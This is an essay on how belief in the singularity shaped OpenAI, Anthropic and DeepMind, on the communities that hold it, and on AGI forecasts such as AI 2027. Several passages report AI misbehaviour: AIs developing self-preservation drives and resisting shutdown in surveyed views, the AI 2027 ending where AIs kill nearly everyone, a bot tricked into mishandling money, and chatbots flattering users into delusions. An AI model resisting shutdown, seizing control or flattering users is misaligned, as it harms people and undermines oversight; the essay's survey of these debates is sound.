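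Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so he had an interest in making its origins sound noble. Documents from before the founding are better evidence. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the second part of the post he thanked several people for reading drafts, among them Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Yudkowsky's institute. On 25 May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He sent that email weeks before the party, so the insult at the fire pit can't fully explain why OpenAI was founded.

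Altman's email shows how the whole industry reasons. Someone who expects superintelligence to come anyway can fear it and still conclude that he should build it. This reasoning also depends on part of Yudkowsky's 2008 position, that it matters a great deal who builds it first.

Money complicated the founders' motives from the start. PBS reports that at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about emails from before OpenAI's founding that discussed whether a for-profit company would be better. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise the money the work required. OpenAI set one up and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

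Amodei, who led the work on OpenAI's language models, thought the Microsoft deal was taking the company in too commercial a direction. According to Metz and colleagues, he and others asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left to start Anthropic in 2021 with about 15 people. Tallinn led its first funding round. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the motive as a "Race to the Top", in which a company that builds AI carefully can publish its safety methods and use them to attract the best staff, so that competitors have to match it. For example, Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them.

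He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The two effects are hard to separate because, although Anthropic can point to practices that others copied, nobody can observe how fast its rivals would have moved without it.

### What Altman credited to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after Yudkowsky had publicly criticised him, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, which the newsletter *Smoking Robot* reproduces, Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

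The tweet was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky had spent twenty years trying to make AI safe and now wanted its development stopped. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed it up isn't believable, because computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton did far more to make AI work. But Altman knew first-hand why he had started OpenAI, and his blog posts from 2015 support what he said about the influence of Yudkowsky's circle. The claim about DeepMind also fits the accounts of Thiel's investment. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) says that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, but Altman had written only that he might deserve the peace prize one day.

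Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. A community that had discussed AGI for years was therefore useful to founders looking for colleagues and investors who would take them seriously.

### The word comes back

Once AGI was a respectable goal, company leaders could talk about the singularity again. In June 2025 Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and predicted that wonders would become routine one after another. The essay takes its event horizon from Vinge, its self-improvement from Good and its smooth curve from Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had argued that the strong versions of these three ideas conflict. Altman uses the vocabulary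 of all three but commits himself mostly to Kurzweil's curve. By June 2026, Hassabis was saying that the world was in the foothills of the singularity.

Engineers also took up Good's vocabulary. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, refers in his comment to "the coming intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky had earlier compared such an explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Leo Gao of OpenAI made the same comparison, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

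### When a forecast organises an industry

Sociologists call forecasts that help to bring about what they predict *performative expectations*. In his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. At first, engineers say that something could be done. Once enough companies and governments accept this, those not working on it look negligent, so they invest, and their investment makes the promise look more credible. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup et al., 2006) argues that expectations guide work, attract allies and justify spending long before a technology exists.

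Moore's Law is the standard example of a prediction that helped to bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. He later changed the doubling period to two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps listing the improvements that each stage of manufacturing had to reach by a given year. A company that made chip-printing machines could then design for chips several years ahead, because its customers were planning for the same chips. Even a manufacturer that doubted the forecast had to keep up with competitors that believed it.

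The forecast gave everyone a shared schedule, but the physics was still hard. Chip research became much less productive, as Thorstad's figures show, and the industry kept pace with the forecast by adding many more researchers.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to AGI. Ordinary hype is a promise of something soon, and it fades when that thing fails to arrive. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague later date, so nobody can check it in the meantime and investment can continue. Supporters of a general-purpose technology can also change its promised use after each disappointment, which was not possible with insulin because everyone knew what it was supposed to do. Venture capitalists, who expect most of their bets to fail, can profit from such a promise if a few people find it convincing enough.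 A risky investment can also seem like a duty if the promise includes saving humanity.

This fits DeepMind's early fundraising well. When Thiel's partners asked where the product was, Hassabis replied that they were asking about a product when he was making the biggest invention in human history. But Belsunces Gonçalves relies on leaders' statements and documents, which record what they promised but not how much of the investment those promises caused. By 2023 investors could also see millions of people using chatbots. The paper ties AGI to people who reject democratic regulation of technology, which doesn't describe Amodei, whose essay proposes laws to restrict his own company.

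Expectations also spread through people. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies an "epistemic community", a network whose members share moral aims and standards for what counts as knowledge. It examines four places where the community forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might meet the argument on a forum, get advice on a career in AI safety, and end up working at a laboratory that hires for it. Members take their assumptions with them into companies, universities and government, which explains how an idea from LessWrong could reach so many of them without a central plan. Spreading this way doesn't make the idea false, since climate scientists also recruit students and share standards of evidence.

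### Would the race have happened anyway?

The argument for influence rests on a chain of events. Believers funded DeepMind when hardly anyone else would. Google bought it, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to rival Google, and some of OpenAI's staff founded Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI. Each time, fear of who might build superintelligence led to another company trying to build it. Fisher and Severini propose adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence explosion, because people who expect a decisive technology have a strong reason to be first.

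The chain also affected how quickly the technology reached the public. When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war." Google had its own language models but rushed out a chatbot only after OpenAI had released one. If OpenAI had not been founded to compete with it, Google might well have kept the technology in its laboratories longer.

But companies with photographs to sort, speech to transcribe and advertisements to place had plenty of reasons to hire neural network researchers, whether or not they had heard of the singularity. In 2012, Hinton and two students showed how well a neural network could recognise objects in photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The Chinese company Baidu offered $12 million for the team, which then held an auction. Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid the price up to $44 million, while DeepMind, the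 bidder with the most ambitious aims, dropped out early because it couldn't afford to continue. When Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, they tested it on machine translation.

The size of the investments supports the same conclusion. Google was soon spending nearly a billion dollars a year on DeepMind, hundreds of times what Thiel had invested, and Amazon and Google invested $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023. Large companies needed to expect a profit from AI before they would spend such amounts, and a prophecy on a mailing list could not have given them that expectation.

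Commercial demand and belief aren't fully separate, however. Page, who ran Google when it bought DeepMind, wanted the merger of people and machines that Kurzweil predicted. Zuckerberg is a clearer example of commercial demand. Hassabis tested him over dinner by mentioning augmented reality and 3-D printing, and found him just as excited about those as about AI, though Zuckerberg was ready to pay more for DeepMind than Google was.

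Strong belief was not enough to produce intelligent machines while computing was weak. In 2000 the Singularity Institute was as convinced as anyone, but it never built its seed AI. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project to develop intelligent computers, which alarmed America and Britain into funding programmes of their own. The expectation was performative on a national scale, since it started a well-funded race, but the race ended without intelligent machines. From about 2012 cheap computing made it possible to train useful neural networks, and people with no interest in the singularity began to fund the work.

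Cheap computing and commercial demand would very probably have led to a race to build powerful AI anyway, though perhaps some years later. Belief in the singularity had a larger effect on who took part and what they aimed at. Without it, the leading companies might have spent the 2010s improving search, translation and advertising, and reached general systems more slowly. Three of the leading AI companies would also have been less likely to have founders who worried about human extinction. Nobody can reliably estimate how much the belief sped up development, because there is no history without it to compare.

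Some of the early patrons have since turned against the people they paid. Gizmodo reported that in lectures in September 2025, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

### Six weeks

If expecting superintelligence can speed up the work, it should also be able to slow it down. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage announcing the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no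 incident had prompted the delay.

That makes it a better test than OpenAI's pause in training earlier in the year, which Altman said a security breach had forced. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic was acting on a forecast rather than reacting to something that had already happened.

A LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one generation of models and would have used its computers for other work in those weeks anyway. Outsiders can't check this. The company also has ordinary commercial reasons to protect its weights and to look responsible to new shareholders. When Anthropic had raised the idea of a global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't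 convinced*). The six-week delay is some evidence against his view, but it was a small sacrifice.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the effects as modelled by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its figures aren't an independent check.

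| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
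| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay counts for so little because research continues in the meantime, and Anthropic can use the results when training starts. The 14-day wait gains more because it applies to every new model, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little too low. The estimate also depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI will take over research, and it measures only time. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the model, they will be worth more than the table shows.

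The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to a drive at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, in which Amodei proposed slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects 50 to 85 km/h and repeats that the driver should stop the car.

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post explained why a worried company might keep building AI. Suppose its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance from 80% to 60%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument holds only if somebody else will certainly go ahead, which each company assumes about the others. Each company also estimates for itself how much safer it is than its rivals. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he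 thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Altman's reason for starting OpenAI in 2015 was that someone would build AI anyway, and that it shouldn't be Google.

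## Who are today's adherents, and what do they expect?

The founders and engineers of AI companies are now a tiny part of the idea's audience. Its largest meeting place is r/singularity, a Reddit forum with about four million members. According to the Hive Index's *r/singularity*, about 130,000 people joined in the nine years from 2013 to 2021. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 1.6 million joined in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024, together about 85% of the membership. Growth has since slowed, with 342,000 joining in 2025 and 223,000 in the first eleven months of 2026.

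Most members therefore joined after chatbots became famous, and many have probably never heard of I. J. Good or the Extropians. Joining takes one click and requires no particular belief. Nobody knows how many of the four million expect AI to transform the world in their lifetime, or how many act on that expectation.

### What r/singularity argues about

Members post almost any news that involves AI. Recent post titles mention an air traffic tool from the American aviation regulator, a member's recent sale of a falling share, and AI getting close to solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Much of the rest is jokes and gossip about technology executives. The Hive Index also sorts a sample of the forum's posts by topic, and in one month it put 17 under "hate", 14 under "tired" and only eight under "singularity".

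In The Lurk Report, a newsletter that follows r/singularity, *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem* describes another month in 2026. Members discussed a robot that had beaten the human time for a half-marathon, and whether AI video had finished Hollywood. They couldn't agree whether it was funny or terrifying that somebody had tricked a bot into mishandling money. A thread about a universal basic income became a fight over who would own the machines. According to the newsletter, members now argue less about whether AI is getting smarter than about what happens when it reaches factories, classrooms and armies. They often disagree about whether the result will be good.

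### The accelerationists

Some enthusiasts found this too gloomy and left. The Latin Times describes r/accelerate as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to r/singularity and r/futurology, which are more sceptical. Its members hope for cures and abundance and want AI developed without delay.

The moderators of r/accelerate exclude opponents of AI, and in 2025 they were also banning some believers. Members may expect godlike machines within a few years, but they may not claim that one already exists. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators had quietly banned more than 100 people who thought they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. One moderator blamed chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" (glazing is slang for flattery).

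Other forums are stricter. One group of 125 members, listed in Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, announces "No decels or neutrals allowed". A decel is someone who wants to slow AI down.

On X, formerly Twitter, the same outlook is called *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. It began in 2022, and its best-known account, Beff Jezos, belongs to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Supporters add "e/acc" to their profile names, post memes about growth and energy, and mock their opponents as "decels" and "doomers". They argue that technology and markets should advance as fast as possible, and that delay also harms people. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", writing that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder.

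The early e/acc writings also profess no special loyalty to biological life. Larry Page told Elon Musk something similar at the birthday party in 2015, but most people on r/accelerate are hoping for something else. People who want AI to cure their illness and people who would be content for machines to replace humanity can both call themselves accelerationists.

### The worried

LessWrong's users mostly write long arguments, forecasts and research notes about how AI might go wrong. They can vote on a comment twice, once for whether it is worth reading and once for whether they agree with it. Readers can therefore upvote a well-argued objection while disagreeing with it, which gives dissenters a better chance of being heard than on Reddit, where a single vote covers both. Users also criticise the site itself. When its 2023 census asked for the best and worst things about the site, "AI content"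 was a common answer to both questions, and some people complained of an echo chamber.

*2022 Survey Results* reports that 17 of 169 people answered yes when asked whether LessWrong is a cult, while 46 said maybe and 106 said no. Another question was whether a stranger in a hooded robe had ever offered them the secrets of the universe, so some of the 17 were probably joking.

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that they should work on the dangers of AI. They overlap with the LessWrong community. In its 2024 census, 26% of respondents counted themselves as effective altruists and another 31% said "sorta". On the effective altruists' own forum, one user ran *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*. The median voter expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2035 and the singularity to follow in 2038 or 2039.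 The user suspected that people working on AI were more likely to vote, and that effective altruists as a whole expect later dates.

One commenter refused to name a median date. They put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at less than one in 10,000, and pointed out that four ambitious AI researchers, Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins, each have a completely different plan for reaching it. To show how little anybody knows, the commenter used a random number generator, which gave 2158 and then 2083, and asked why a forecaster should do better. This position is inconsistent, because if nobody can predict when a research problem will be solved, the commenter can't be 99.99% sure that it won't be solved within ten years. A forum that bans neutrals would have removed this commenter, but here other users kept discussing the poll with them.

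The pause campaigns share the same fears but focus on politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands that year, wants an international treaty. It organises volunteers online, lobbies politicians and protests outside AI companies. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest, but a separate group, Stop AI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Some campaigners are as angry with effective altruists who take jobs at AI companies as with the accelerationists, because they think those jobs contribute to the AI race.

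### Reading the comments

To measure the mood of these forums, a team led by the computer scientist Jiebo Luo collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 Reddit forums in roughly the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They used ChatGPT and other language-processing tools to identify the themes and feelings in the comments, and compared technology forums such as r/singularity and r/technology with others such as r/futurology and r/wallstreetbets.

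The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI—the tech community or the general public?* reports that people on the technology forums held stronger opinions in both directions. They praised productivity gains and openly shared models, and worried about ethics, regulation and chatbots that make things up. Comments elsewhere tended to describe AI as a way to improve society, though they also discussed lost jobs. Luo thinks the technology forums are more polarised because their users know more about the subject.

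A simpler explanation for the apparent polarisation is that Luo's team put r/singularity, whose users came because AI excites them, in the same category as r/technology, a general news forum. If one forum is enthusiastic and another is hostile, their combined comments will look polarised even if hardly anybody inside either forum disagrees. r/futurology is also an odd choice to represent the general public. The average forum in the study contributed only 87 comments, too few to say much about most of them individually.

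Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, covered a much longer period, from 2005 to early 2023, on 26 subreddits about AI. They used software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treated each group as a topic, and followed it over time. They also mapped who replied to whom. The topics fell into four types:

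- vanishing, such as self-driving cars
- ephemeral, such as the metaverse
- emerging, such as machines replacing people at work
- resurgent, such as AI and civilisation

Discussions of vanishing and ephemeral topics were shallow, narrow and uncontroversial. Most emerging and resurgent topics had deeper, broader or more controversial discussions. Interest in AI's effect on civilisation, the topic closest to the singularity, kept returning after it had faded, unlike interest in the metaverse. But the data end in early 2023, before most of r/singularity's present members joined.

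By early 2026, discussion of AI safety on Reddit was spread across many topics. Among 6,374 posts from about a month that winter, the largest of 23 topics accounted for only a tenth. The most negative posts were about lost jobs, AI-generated spam, AI in schools and loss of trust in particular companies. Human extinction, which dominates discussion on LessWrong, was not among the most negative topics.

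All of this leaves out people who read but never post. LessWrong's censuses give some idea of their numbers, because silent readers can answer them too. In 2023, 42% of respondents had never posted or commented, and in 2024 a third had not. The true share is probably much higher, since people who never comment are also less likely to answer a long questionnaire. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which the organiser didn't believe was true of users in general. A forum of four million must have an enormous silent majority. Researchers who collect comments can't tell whether these readers are calmer or more frightened than the people who post, or only interested in videos of robots. They can't even count the people who do post unless they check how many comments came from the same few users.

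### The typical LessWrong reader

Surveys are a better source on adherents' beliefs and backgrounds. LessWrong's readers have held eleven censuses since 2009, and the organisers have usually asked respondents what year they expect the singularity.

| Census | Respondents | Median year for the singularity | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | 58 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 69 |
| 2022 | 186 | 2043 | 21 |
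| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 17 |
| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 16 |

The big shift to earlier dates came between 2016 and 2022. In the 2016 census, which had 3,083 participants, about three-quarters or more of those who gave a date chose one later than the 2022 median. The 2022 census had only 186 volunteers, who could easily have differed from the 2016 group, so its median alone would prove little, but the next two censuses confirmed the shift.

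The medians leave out people who don't expect a singularity. In 2024, only 201 of the 279 respondents gave a year. In at least one early census, respondents had to give a date on the assumption that the singularity happens, which left no sensible answer for readers who think it never will. The table therefore shows when believers expect the singularity, but not what share of readers are believers.

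In 2023 the organiser also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median date for the singularity. Voters in the effective altruists' poll expected expert-level AI later and the singularity sooner, with only three or four years between them, which implies a much faster takeoff.

The respondents are an unusual group. In 2024 their median age was 31, and 92% were male at birth. About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI itself. Atheists made up 78% and agnostics another 11%. About half lived in the United States. These proportions had hardly changed since 2022. A reader who was 31 in 2024 and expected the singularity in 2040 would be 47 by then, with a good part of a career still ahead.

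The same people express both hope and fear. The median respondent in 2024 gave a 30% chance that some catastrophe, not necessarily AI, would kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100. The median chance that somebody alive today will reach the age of 1,000 was 25%. The median for the catastrophe question had been 65% in 2023, but that year the question's heading referred to the chance of a catastrophe while its text referred to the chance of avoiding one. The organiser fixed the question, so the drop to 30% is not good evidence of growing optimism.

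The LessWrong results can't be generalized to the other communities. Nobody has surveyed r/singularity's four million members on these questions in a comparable way, and they are probably less educated on average, and more likely to be women, than the 279 volunteers from LessWrong, a site with very long posts.

### How far are adherents from everybody else?

Adherents have long expected AGI sooner than most researchers do. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median estimate of 2045 for superhuman AI. In a later survey of 352 machine learning researchers, the median estimate for AI that beats human workers at every task was 2061.

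In the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave newer results in 2026 from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey that attracted people who already follow AI forecasting. The Pew Research Center polled 5,410 American adults in August 2024, but asked about AI's effects instead of its arrival.

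| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
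| Forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis, 2025 | When will there be human-level machine intelligence? | Median 2030 |
| Effective altruists' forum poll | When will AI do the intellectual tasks of expert humans? | Median 2035 |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | The same | Median 2030 |
| American adults, 2024 | Will AI's effect on the country over 20 years be positive? | 17% said yes |

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The panellists gave a year on the assumption that such a system arrives before 2100. An AI that did most experts' intellectual work would be enough for the LessWrong question and would arrive years earlier, so the definitions explain part of the 20-year gap between 2030 and 2050.

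AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and when they will be able to automate every occupation. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, there should be few occupations left that they can't automate. A respondent with a settled view of the future would have given similar dates, so many of the researchers were evidently reacting to how the questions were worded.

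Answers about danger depend just as much on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the same institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as one in some number, with examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The essay's main complaint is that the institute gave its panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, and even the slowest included very capable AI, so anyone who expected less had no scenario to choose. The panel gave the slowest scenario 28%, but this figure doesn't show how many of them thought it was too fast.

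With that caveat, many AI researchers share some of the adherents' fear. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, cites a median estimate of about a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, from the survey by Grace and colleagues. Researchers' answers vary widely. In the previous round, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*, 48% gave at least a 10% chance and 25% gave zero. About three-quarters of the forecasting enthusiasts gave more than 10%.

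Those enthusiasts predicted AI's test scores for 2025 about right but overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who discuss AI every day may easily assume that everyone else soon will too.

Experts' views have been moving closer to those of the adherents. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them brought their dates forward in recent years, though it considers none of them especially reliable. The superforecasters also came to see AI as more important. In the summer of 2025, their most common view was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By 2026, the most common view, chosen by 43%, was that it would be the technology of the century.

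A 30-year-old who accepts the experts' median estimate of 2050 expects AGI within their lifetime, and differs from an adherent mainly in not acting on that expectation. The American public is further from the adherents' view. In the Pew poll, only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on their country, compared with 56% of the AI experts Pew questioned.

### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied (about 10%) rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said how well they knew eight technical terms. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

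Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, AI is a *controllable tool*. It will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Respondents with these beliefs tended to want AGI sooner. In the second, AI is an *uncontrollable agent*, more like a new species than a piece of software, which will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with six of the statements, and the average rating in each profession.

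| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
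| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Every average in the column for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study, so they may have learned their views from the same teachers.

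The clusters also group beliefs that only tend to go together, and Field's threshold for linking two beliefs was a correlation of just 0.25. Many people fit neither pattern. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That is reasonable, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to work on it.

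Field found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the term for the argument in Bostrom's book about why machines would avoid being switched off. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. But the causation may run the other way, because people who are already worried have a reason to learn the vocabulary. Yudkowsky coined another of the terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", and knowing it mainly shows that someone has spent time around LessWrong. The most worried respondents, however, were slightly less familiar with machine learning.

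The last two rows of the table show the disagreement more clearly than the two labels do. Safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than the others to expect drives for self-preservation, but they were far more doubtful that people could always turn the machine off. Confidence in being able to turn it off also varied with attitudes to speed, averaging 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted it never built. An accelerationist and a PauseAI volunteer can agree on how powerful AI will become, and when, and still want opposite policies because they disagree about whether people could always turn it off.

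## How do forecasts spread through these communities, and how independent are they?

When twenty people give similar dates for AGI, their agreement is strong evidence only if they reached those dates separately. AI forecasters tend to read the same blogs and reports, and many know one another. The scenario "AI 2027" has had an unusually large influence on their dates, and its authors have publicly changed their own dates several times.

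### A scenario with a year in its title

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong, a year-by-year story of AI development. He had meant to continue to AGI but stopped at 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that anyone who missed the publication date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the post. He left in 2024 in a public split with the company and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

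The sequel, AI 2027, came out in April 2025. Its other authors were Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting competition run by the research organisation RAND. AI 2027 describes a fictional American company whose AIs take over its programming, then its research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and the AIs kill nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down in time to keep control.

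The team based the story on trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. To date the first step, automated programming, they relied heavily on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. It calls this length the AI's *time horizon*. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

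Alexander brought the scenario a large audience that already trusted him on other subjects. He rewrote the team's drafts and appeared with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*, he also helped with the team's blog and wrote or co-wrote a post there on the scenario's critics. He later said he would stop writing for the blog because going on the podcast to promote the work had probably made him look more central to it than he was. The wiki page *AI Futures Project* reproduces this statement.

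The forecast soon spread beyond LessWrong. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. In August 2026 the AI safety podcast AXRP discussed it at length in *50* (2026). Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that year, according to the AI Futures Project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, had made a similar case in June 2024 in a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness". He estimated how many powers of ten computing and better algorithms had added since 2019, assumed a similar increase over the next four years, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He then started an investment fund with the same name as the essay. Both authors had worked at OpenAI and extended similar trends, so their forecasts together give less support for 2027 than two independent ones would.

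### The dates move later, then earlier

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to mean that the team was predicting AGI in 2027. In January 2026 the team published a correction, which Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes. They said they had never been confident of that year and that the press had misreported their newer forecasts. A scenario has to put each event in a particular month, but the team's forecasts spread the probability over many years.

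Their later forecasts concern two milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher*, which is harder to build, is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
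| April 2025 | In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027 |
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

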